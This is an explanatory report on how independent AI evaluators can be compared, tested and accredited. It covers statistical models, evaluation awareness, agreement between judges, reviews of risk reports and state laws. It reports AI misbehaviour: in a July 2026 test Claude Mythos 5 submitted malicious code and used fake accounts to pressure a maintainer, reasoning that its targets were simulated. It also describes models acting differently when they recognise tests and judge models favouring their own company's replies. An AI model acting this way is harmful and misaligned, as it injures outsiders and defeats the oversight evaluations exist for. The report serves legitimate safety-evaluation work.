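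The model is "hierarchical" because it treats the evaluators as members of a group and estimates how much the group varies. It then moves each evaluator's estimate towards the group's average, by an amount that depends on how much data the evaluator has. In a simple case:

weight on the evaluator's own result = between-evaluator variance / (between-evaluator variance + within-evaluator variance / number of runs)

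In an invented example, a group of evaluators averages 70, with a standard deviation of 4 points between evaluators and 4.6 between runs, and one evaluator reports 80. If the 80 comes from one run, its weight is 16/(16 + 21), or 0.43, and the model's estimate is about 74. If it comes from 20 runs, its weight is 0.94 and the estimate is about 79. This weighting keeps an organiser from overreacting to one lucky run. But when a dissenter with few runs is right and the majority is wrong, it also pulls the dissenter's estimate towards the majority's.

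Two evaluators can measure different things even when their data are identical, as in an example from Luettgau and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. An evaluator that averages over all the questions would report about 78%, while one that gives the two subjects equal weight would report about 66%.

They also propose treating two AI models as performing equally well if the narrower of their two ranges lies completely inside the wider one. This would be a poor rule for comparing evaluators, because an evaluator with very few runs has a wide range and would appear to agree with almost every other evaluator. It is safer to set a limit in advance, such as 4 points either way, and check whether the whole range for the difference between the two evaluators falls within it.

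Simpler methods that ignore the grouping of the data can produce spurious differences between models, according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which compares four ways of calculating uncertainty. On a test of agents, hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates as the amount of data changed. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use a related method to estimate how difficult each question is and how much each source contributes to the variance. NIST, which published their report, acknowledges that such models need more assumptions than simple averages, but notes that analysts can check some of these assumptions and may find faults in the test by doing so. The statistical model can also include a term for graders. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*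 presents a framework that assesses the judge models while addressing the main question about the models under test.

No statistical model can separate the effects of components that always change together, as institutes and settings did in the cybersecurity tests that Seah and colleagues report. Swapping components is still the best way to separate their effects.

### When the model recognises the test

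Two evaluators can do everything correctly and still see different behaviour, because the model may act differently when it suspects a test. For example, a realistic office simulation might produce more misconduct than an obviously artificial one.

Models are good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' scores were equivalent to picking out the test from a random pair, one record of each kind, 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best.

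These figures describe how well models can recognize tests when prompted, but a model may not consider whether it is being tested on its own. The figures also depend on method. Models rated records of Claude's work as more like real use than records of GPT's or Gemini's, and using the same questions for every model understated some models' ability. Two evaluators could therefore easily disagree about how well a model recognizes tests.

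The set-up affects how often models suspect they are being tested. UK AISI built a scaffold that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and found that models considered whether they were being tested much less often than with Petri, the auditing tool it was based on. But a more realistic scenario may not be enough, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more.

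It is less clear whether suspicion changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, from single replies to controlling a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. But this may be because the tasks that look more like tests are also easier to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that it might be in a simulated test where it was expected to refuse, decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

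Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, its effect on a score could be small. Across all models in *SayDo*, suspicion appeared in 19% of single-reply episodes and 6% of robot-control episodes. If a model's unsafe rate were 24% when suspicious and 39% otherwise, those two levels of suspicion would produce overall rates of about 36% and 38%. An organiser would need more evidence before attributing a 20-point gap to test recognition.

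Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested have given mixed results. According to the review of earlier work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning of open-weight models, and the answers changed little. Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' internal activations instead, and found effects that differed in size and even direction between models. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so someone reading the transcripts can miss the cause.

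An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to settle the question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AISI hacking test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

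XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations, which investigated separately, agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. It would help to run the newer models in two versions of the scenario that differ only in how much they resemble a test. If the models behave well only in the more test-like version, recognition is the likelier explanation.

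Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. A mention of a test in the transcript therefore doesn't by itself show that an evaluator was wrong to report misconduct.

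Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may be hiding what it would otherwise do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. An organiser comparing evaluators should accept such a refusal as a legitimate result if the evaluator supplies its evidence.

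### Shared result formats

Most published results don't include enough information for even the second step of the procedure. The *Evaluation Cards* project applied its reporting framework to about 100,000 public results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

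Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups with results from several organisations, the scores differed by more than 5%. The project applies that threshold everywhere and ignores sampling error, so some of these disagreements are probably due to chance, but nobody can tell which ones without the evaluation settings.

Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere created Every Eval Ever, a database and file format meant to make such comparisons easier. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, each record has four parts: who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. Evaluators can also add the model's answer to every prompt. Converters translate results from HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect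 into this format, so evaluators don't have to change their software.

If two results conflict, the database keeps both, and contributors can't delete or quietly overwrite a record. The team reran some of HELM's tests and converted both sets of scores to the shared format. Most of the scores matched, and the team traced the mismatches to defects in procedure.

The organiser of a comparison should require the optional answers to individual prompts as well as the settings. Software can then line up the items and list every difference in settings within minutes, leaving the evaluators more time for transcripts and swaps. A common log format also makes the statistical work easier, because the *HiBayES* software reads Inspect's logs directly. But a format records only the settings its designers thought of. The basic fields that Evaluation Cards checks don't include the hardware or the random seed,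 so two records can match in every field and still come from different set-ups.

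## Comparing expert judgements

Some evaluations end in a judgement instead of a score. An evaluator may have to say how serious a failure is, whether a company's safeguards are good enough, or whether the risk from a model is low. Two competent evaluators can read the same evidence and disagree.

Suppose a model deleted a user's files in 2 of 500 runs. Two evaluators might interpret this differently, with one blaming a confusing instruction and the other concluding that the model ignores limits when a task gets difficult. They might instead agree that the model will delete files in about one task in 250, but have different thresholds for what a client should accept. Or they might have different evidence, because one read logs that the other never saw. An organiser needs to know the cause of a disagreement because each cause has a different remedy.

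### Many analysts, one set of data

Researchers in other fields have given many teams the same data to measure how much competent people differ. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had done a task about risky gambles. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, the teams received the raw scans and could also use a version that the organisers had already processed. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was significantly active. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary, lists the share of teams that answered yes to each question. Most teams agreed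 on some questions, with 84% answering yes to one and only 6% answering yes to some others. But on five questions, between 22% and 37% answered yes, against the majority.

The commentary adds that the yes-or-no format caused some of the disagreement. Two teams with almost the same result can give opposite answers if only one result reaches statistical significance. The same can happen when AI evaluators must call a risk either acceptable or unacceptable.

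Lack of skill doesn't seem to be the main explanation. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested a claim about immigration and support for social policies. Of their 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the claim, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data couldn't test it. Neither the researchers' competence nor their possible biases explained the spread. The evidence is mixed, though, because *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* found that experience did matter across 38 analyses of data from another kind of brain imaging. On one of its data sets, at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses, and agreement was lower where earlier research gave less guidance.

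These studies are a good reason not to treat an evaluator as incompetent merely because it disagrees with its peers. They are a poor guide to how much AI evaluators will disagree, for several reasons:

- The teams all had the same data. AI evaluators usually run their own tests, so they can also differ in their evidence.
- Statisticians have a conventional threshold for significance. Nobody has an equivalent for "low risk", which probably makes disagreement worse.
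- The teams couldn't scan more brains to settle an argument, whereas AI evaluators can often run the model again.
- Seventy teams show how opinion is distributed. Two or three AI evaluators can't.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two evaluators give the same verdict. But they would agree on some cases even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

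kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of cases on which two evaluators would both say "pass" or both say "fail" if each kept its own pass rate but gave its verdicts at random. Suppose they judge 100 transcripts, each passes half, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

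Kappa can fall sharply when nearly every case passes. In each row of this table the evaluators agree on 90 of 100 transcripts and have the same pass rate as each other:

| Both pass | Both fail | They disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

The low kappa in the last row is a useful warning, although statisticians often describe it as a flaw that kappa can be low when agreement is high. Each evaluator failed five transcripts, but no transcript was failed by both, so their 90% agreement came entirely from transcripts they both passed.

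Kappa's main weakness is that it becomes unstable when failures are rare. If two of the five failure verdicts had fallen on the same case, kappa would have been 0.37 instead of −0.05. Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when most cases pass. For the last row it would be 0.89, which gives little reassurance if the purpose was to find dangerous behaviour. An organiser should publish the counts themselves, so that readers can see how many failures both evaluators found.

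### Judge models on the same answers

In the government institutes' joint exercises, judge models were often more lenient than people. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, examined how much judge models differ from one another. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would notice the missing information instead of giving a confident answer anyway. The same four models then graded all 200 replies.

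| Judge | Share of all replies passed | Share of GPT-5.5's replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76% | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 72% | 67% |

Pairs of judges agreed on 88% of replies on average, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges, was 0.65. The judges disagreed enough to change the ranking. GPT-5.5 came second of the four models when it was the only judge, but third when the full panel judged. After allowing for GPT-5.5's general leniency, Afrasyab estimates that it favoured its own replies by about 10 points, although with only 50 replies this could be chance. The tendency of judges to favour their own company's model was clearer across all four judges together.

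Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. One passed 52% and the other 70%, while the judges passed between 66% and 84%. The clinicians agreed on 74% of replies, with a kappa of 0.47, so on this measure the experts differed more than the judge models did. The judges' closer agreement didn't make them right, since the stricter clinician would have failed about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges passed. This fits the earlier evidence that judge models share errors.

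Some of the disagreement came from badly posed questions. The judges were unanimous on 88% of the replies where deleting text really had left too little information to answer, but on only 56% of the replies to administrative or rewriting tasks, for which expressing uncertainty isn't obviously the right response. An organiser who finds low agreement should therefore check whether the criterion suits the cases before blaming the evaluators.

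Evaluators can give similar scores but disagree about what a model did wrong. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, compared a judge model's scores with those of five people for each of 50 scenarios testing a model's honesty and safety. On a five-point scale, the judge was within a point of the people's average in 84% of scenarios. But when both had to identify which listed faults the model had committed, their choices barely overlapped, scoring 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for the listed good behaviours. The people also disagreed with one another about three times as much on borderline cases as on clear failures. Organisers should therefore collect reasons as well as verdicts, and include enough borderline cases to reveal differences.

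### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A company's risk report consists largely of judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

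Whether four such arguments justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts at even odds of misalignment and each argument cuts the odds to a third of what they were. If the four arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If all four would miss the same well-hidden fault, together they count for little more than one, and the probability is about 25%. A reviewer who thinks the arguments share such a weakness could accept all of Anthropic's evidence and still reject its conclusion.

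In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback and kept all their conclusions.

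This review, like any review of a written report, produced no second measurement, so agreement between METR and Anthropic on this section would be weaker evidence than agreement between two evaluators who had each tested the model.

A company's veto over reviews is a problem even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell whether it suppressed a harsher review. It is better to let the company redact only confidential information and let the reviewer disclose any redactions. METR had those terms, and much more non-public data, for its November review of the section on AI automating research and development.

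In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But unlike Anthropic, it thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research in the same Risk Report, so anyone comparing verdicts over time has to check which version each was based on.

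METR had objected to something else in the February report, Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. This is a disagreement about interpretation, and it doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high.

### Two accounts of the July 2026 test

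UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of Claude Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders on 23 October. Researchers from both organisations had access to the unredacted transcripts, so this case is closer to two assessments of the same evidence.

Anthropic and UK AISI agree on what happened, although their figures can look inconsistent. Anthropic counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. UK AISI counted them in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, in its first report on the incident, in August. UK AISI's total includes runs of other models, and the tenth run with unsanctioned actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

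They also largely agree on why it happened. In August the UK researchers were still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues started their simulation of the incident just before the worst attack. To the summary that the model used to remember its earlier work, they added up to 16 details indicating that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

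They conclude that the model probably engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it carry on with its task. Its bad arguments all supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. For instance, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the programmer wasn't real, though plenty of real programmers keep such files.

Anthropic had already reached a similar view in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which attributes this incident, and others in Anthropic's own testing, to motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and poor operational security. UK AISI also suggests that the model's alignment training worked less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. The two explanations are compatible, since uneven training could produce that willingness to do harm.

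The clearest difference, which XenoSpectrum reported, is over why newer models behaved better. In 100 simulated scenarios, each run several times, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or less. But the later models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic presumably attributes more of it to its training.

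This is mainly a difference of interpretation, because the two groups shared and discussed their findings. A difference in evidence may also contribute, since Anthropic knows what it changed and UK AISI lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trains its models. If UK AISI saw that information and still wasn't convinced, the organisations could rule out a difference in evidence. Different thresholds don't explain the disagreement, since the question was why the models had improved, not whether they were safe enough.

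Because the groups worked closely together, their agreement about motivated reasoning is weaker evidence than two independent reports would have been. UK AISI also used an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, to run the simulations and classify the results. If Opus 5 was lenient towards other Anthropic models, the later ones would look better than they were. That risk is probably smaller than in the medical study, because malicious code being sent is easier to recognise than an inappropriate answer. METR is also due to review the transcripts. It could reduce both concerns by using a different judge and recording its conclusions before discussing them with either group.

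### A form for reporting judgements

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) comments on the adequacy of Anthropic's information separately from the rigour of its analysis. An organiser can extend this idea by having every evaluator complete the same form. Here two invented evaluators have studied the same 300 simulated runs:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| **Observations:** what did the model do, and under what conditions? | No attacks in 300 runs. It mentioned a possible test in 240 of them. | Same |
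| **Inferences:** what does this imply about real use, and what else could explain it? | The training worked. The attack rate in real use is probably below 1%. | The model may behave well because it recognises tests. Only the other 60 runs are good evidence, so the rate could be as high as 5%. |
| **Threshold:** what level is acceptable, and who chose it? | At most 2%, set by the client in advance | Same |
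| **Confidence:** how likely is it that the model meets the threshold, and what would change your mind? | 90%. An attack in a more realistic scenario would lower this. | 60%. Another 90 runs without an attack or any mention of a test would raise it. |
| **Verdict** | Acceptable | Not yet shown to be acceptable |

The figures of 1% and 5% are the highest attack rates that would still produce no attacks in 300 and 60 runs respectively at least 5% of the time. The evaluators first disagree about what the runs imply, so debating the threshold further would waste time. B's answer on confidence also suggests a test that could settle the disagreement. With 150 unsuspicious runs and no attacks, B's upper limit would fall to about 2%.

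The observations should contain only what another evaluator could confirm from the logs. For example, "The tests failed, and the model told the user they had passed" is an observation, while "The model deceived its user" is an inference. Evaluators should give their confidence as a number, because "unlikely" could mean 5% to one of them and 30% to another. They should also be free to answer that the evidence can't settle the question, which was the case for 12 of the conclusions in the immigration study.

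If evaluators gathered their own evidence, the organiser can find the source of a disagreement in three rounds. In the first, evaluators judge from their own evidence with their own thresholds. In the second, they keep their thresholds but all judge from the pooled evidence. In the third, they judge the pooled evidence with a common threshold. A disagreement that disappears in the second round came from differences in evidence, one that disappears in the third came from differences in thresholds, and one that remains after the third is probably about interpretation. The organiser should keep the first-round forms, because evaluators may change their answers out of deference to the others.

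### When to report a range

Evaluators shouldn't publish a range of opinions about something they can check. If one of them misread a log, it should correct its judgement, and if B's extra runs are affordable, someone should do them. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that researchers who combine many analyses of the same brain-scan data generally assume that every analysis is valid. A range of judgements likewise makes sense only after the organiser has removed those that rest on a mistake.

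A range is the better choice when the evaluators have seen the same evidence, still disagree, and can't afford or devise a test that would settle it. The organiser might then report that estimates of the attack rate run from below 1% to 5%, depending on whether the model behaves as well in real use as it does when it suspects a test. Pressing A and B to agree on 3% would produce a figure that neither believes and hide why they disagree. Where only their thresholds differ, the organiser can report the estimate they share and let clients apply their own thresholds.

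If the evaluators share a false assumption, the true rate may lie well outside such a range, which readers may mistake for a confidence interval.

A client must still decide whether to use the model. It can choose a rule before seeing the judgements, such as following the most cautious evaluator when a mistake would be irreversible and the middle judgement when a mistake would be easy to undo. Following the most cautious evaluator leads to more false alarms as the group grows. If each of ten evaluators has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. When only one evaluator raises a warning, the client could therefore run further tests and reject the model only if those tests support the warning or can't resolve it.

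## Using the results to qualify evaluators

Clients and governments will want to use comparison results to decide which evaluators to trust. An evaluator can do badly in a round by chance or because the organiser's test was faulty, so the more a result could harm an evaluator, the stronger the evidence should be.

| Use | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | The organiser tells the evaluator how its results compared with the right answers and with other results | One round, even with a provisional assigned value |
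| Corrective action | The evaluator finds the cause of a failure, fixes it and shows that the fix works | One clear failure against an independent answer, such as a z-score beyond 3 |
| Limits on its work | The evaluator loses approval for one kind of evaluation | Repeated failures in that kind of work, on new test models, after a chance to fix the cause |
| Loss of all approval | The evaluator can no longer do any work that requires approval | Persistent failures in several kinds of work, a refusal to correct them, or proven dishonesty |

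Laboratory accreditation follows a similar order. ILAC requires accreditation bodies to check that a laboratory with unsatisfactory results has taken prompt and appropriate corrective action, and to have a process for dealing with persistent poor performance.

Under CLIA, the US rules for clinical laboratories, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year for most tests and must get at least four right each time. The rules treat failure as persistent, and the laboratory as officially unsuccessful, only if it fails two rounds in a row or two out of three. Even then, the government can respond to a first offence by ordering training or technical help instead of a penalty.

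A laboratory that gets each sample right 90% of the time has an 8% chance of failing any one round, but only a 2% chance of failing at least two rounds out of three. For a laboratory that is right 60% of the time, the chances are 66% and 74%. Waiting for a second failure therefore protects good laboratories and still catches most weak ones within a year, but a weak laboratory can keep working in the meantime. For dangerous kinds of AI evaluation, an organiser could require a second evaluator to check the work of any evaluator that has failed one round.

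### Approval for one kind of work

An evaluator that runs benchmarks well may be poor at finding hidden behaviours, so a good result in one shouldn't earn approval for the other. ILAC deals with this by having laboratories group their tests into "areas of technical competence", each defined by the technique, the property measured and the type of product tested. A result for one test counts towards others in the same area if the laboratory can show that the tests are equivalent. Work that needs different qualifications, training or equipment usually belongs in a different area.

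By that rule, AI evaluation has at least four areas:

- running automated benchmarks;
- eliciting an AI agent's best performance;
- finding hidden behaviours;
- judging whether a company's safeguards or safety arguments are adequate.

The last is the hardest to test, because competent evaluators can disagree and there may be no right answer to score them against. An organiser could check whether evaluators report the evidence accurately, but shouldn't yet approve or reject anyone based on their conclusions.

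Others have also proposed approving evaluators by type of work. Kalkar and colleagues say that an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms shouldn't automatically be approved to assess hacking abilities. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend accreditation with several tiers and "specialty endorsements". Narrower areas make approval more informative but more expensive. If each area needed ten faulty and ten clean models, four areas would take 80 models per round.

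Approval could apply to people or to organisations. Kalkar and colleagues propose certifying individual evaluators, and making an organisation's approval depend on its staff holding current certificates. This would help clients check who is doing the work. But a model's score also depends on the organisation's scaffold, its grading and how much time it gives its staff, none of which an individual's certificate covers. It is better to test an organisation's usual team with its usual tools, and to retest if most of the team leaves.

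### What the law requires now

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a scheme in which an accredited certification body would run the proficiency tests, and a separate oversight body would approve organisations and could revoke approval. These institutions don't exist yet, and neither do the criteria, so the oversight body would start by checking what it can already verify, such as technical expertise and documented quality management, and add requirements as researchers validate methods.

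Three US states have passed laws that involve independent evaluators. California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, lets evaluators apply to become "independent verification organizations". The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements and criteria. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether applicants:

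- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment;
- have staff with enough technical expertise;
- manage conflicts of interest;
- are independent of the companies they assess.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending approval, and the grounds it must consider include conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an evaluator's competence. The law doesn't require a comparison or proficiency test, but the agency could add one because the listed criteria are only a minimum. No developer has to hire an approved evaluator.

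Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise, and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Kalkar and colleagues add that the law requires auditors to be financially independent of the developers but doesn't say who approves them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the auditor's task as assessing whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. A good result in a model-testing comparison would be only partial evidence of competence for that task.

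Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a voluntary pilot in which approved organisations will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. According to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations, and a policy institute must evaluate the programme and make recommendations.

Kalkar and colleagues' summary of these laws lists no comparison or proficiency test in Illinois or Connecticut either. The Connecticut pilot would be a convenient place to try one, because a handful of evaluators will work to the same standards and someone is already required to study how well the pilot works.

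### Do known tests predict ordinary work?

People may take more care when they know they are being tested. To limit this, CLIA requires laboratories to treat test samples like patients' samples, with the same staff and methods. Laboratories may not discuss their results with each other before the deadline. They also may not send a test sample to another laboratory, even if they would normally send a patient's sample there. A laboratory that does so intentionally can lose its certificate for at least a year.

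These rules can't remove the difference entirely. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) describes a blind study in which the US Centers for Disease Control sent prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories through methadone clinics, as if they came from patients. Depending on the laboratory, staff missed barbiturates in 11% to 94% of the samples that contained them, and amphetamines in 19% to 100%. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories were more careful with samples they knew were tests. The study is 40 years old and covers one poorly performing field, so its figures can't be used to estimate how large the difference would be for AI evaluators.

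If an evaluator knows it is being tested, passing shows what it can do when it tries, but its ordinary work may be worse. A failure is more informative, because the evaluator had every reason to do its best.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has shown that a laboratory can run blind tests routinely. Its quality staff prepare fake cases and submit them as ordinary police work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl et al., 2020) reports that the center submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

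A later report on the center's firearms section covers 570 conclusions from blind cases. None was unsatisfactory, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. AI evaluators could also avoid mistakes by declining to reach a verdict. An organiser should accept an inconclusive answer when the evidence is weak, but report how often each evaluator gives one.

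Blind tests are harder to arrange in AI. A forensic laboratory handles thousands of cases, whereas an AI evaluator may have only a few clients and know all of them well. There are two practical ways to do it:

- **Hidden transcripts.** If an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts to grade for a client, the client can mix in 30 that experts have already graded. This is cheap, but it tests only grading.
- **A hidden test model.** A developer can submit a model with a planted behaviour as if it were about to be released. This tests the whole process, but it costs as much as a real evaluation and takes up scarce staff time.

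Evaluators should agree in advance that they may receive such tests without being told when. If the model is hidden, an administrator must also tell the evaluator the truth before the evaluator publishes a warning or alerts a regulator.

### Incentives to cheat or go easy

**Developers can choose lenient evaluators.** Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. SB 813 bans payments that depend on an assessment's result, but lets evaluators charge market rates to the companies they assess, so an evaluator could still be lenient with a company in the hope of being hired again. A test the evaluator knows about won't reveal this, because the evaluator can be strict with the organiser's models and lenient with a paying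 client's.

As a remedy, Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that developers would pay into. An independent administrator would choose the evaluator for each job. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The scheme would need legislation and a new institution, and some evaluators would need time to learn unfamiliar systems.

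Brundage and colleagues suggest a cheaper measure: standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. One such term could require a developer to disclose every evaluator it approached and every evaluation it ended early. Disclosure would expose some confidential business dealings, and readers might wrongly assume that an evaluator left because it found something bad.

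**Evaluators can prepare for a test in ways that make their results unrepresentative.** They might assign their best people, work far longer than usual or practise on published test models. Some preparation is useful, since a tool built for a test may also improve the evaluator's ordinary work. The organiser can check whether the effort was typical by requiring a log of staff, hours and computing costs and comparing it with the evaluator's recent client work. Suppose an evaluator spends 400 hours on the test but usually gives clients 80. The organiser could report the result as what the evaluator can do in 400 hours, or cap the hours in the next round. Auditing these logs takes time and requires access to confidential client records. Using new test models in every round would make practice on old ones less useful, but the organiser would have to pay for them.

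A ban on outside help like CLIA's would also be sensible, because a weak evaluator could otherwise pass by hiring a strong one for the test. An evaluator that uses subcontractors for client work should declare them, and any approval should cover only that combination of organisations.

**Organisers may compete with the participants.** An organiser that also sells evaluations could design a test to suit its own methods, or learn its rivals' techniques from their logs. Kalkar and colleagues would bar the oversight body from conducting evaluations, and the same rule would work for the organiser. But many of the people who know how to build good test models work for evaluators or developers. UK AISI and Anthropic, for example, have built several of the best-known test models and also evaluate models.

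A neutral organiser could pay several evaluators to train the models, but design the test and judge the results itself, as ISO/IEC 17043 requires. No evaluator would be scored on a model it had helped to train, so the organiser would need to buy extra models to give every evaluator a full set. It would also need to hire enough experts to check the models.

### Objections

Scoring evaluators against known answers works even with one participant, so it avoids the statistical problem of having too few evaluators. ILAC also accepts small comparisons that laboratories organise among themselves, provided they follow the relevant requirements for proficiency tests. Where few laboratories do a kind of work, ILAC says other ways of checking results become especially important.

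Having few evaluators causes two practical problems. With five participants, people may guess which evaluator is behind each code, so the organiser should publish less detail than it would for fifty. Removing one of the five would also cut the supply of evaluators by a fifth. That is a good reason to try correcting an evaluator's problems and limiting the work it is approved for before removing it, but no evaluator should stay approved for work it repeatedly fails at.

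The pace of change is a more serious objection. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months. They also mention a two-year privacy credential as a possible template for certifying evaluators. In that time, a lab releasing a model every two months would bring out about twelve, and evaluators would probably replace much of their software.

Approval should therefore expire sooner, perhaps after a year, and a major change of staff or tools should require an earlier retest. ILAC lists staff turnover and the stability of a technique among the factors that determine how often a laboratory should be tested. Ohio's proposed HB 628 would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete. An organiser can also let participants use any method and score only their results, so the test doesn't discourage new methods. But the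 test models will become outdated too, and an evaluator that finds the behaviours planted in them may still miss faults in newer models.

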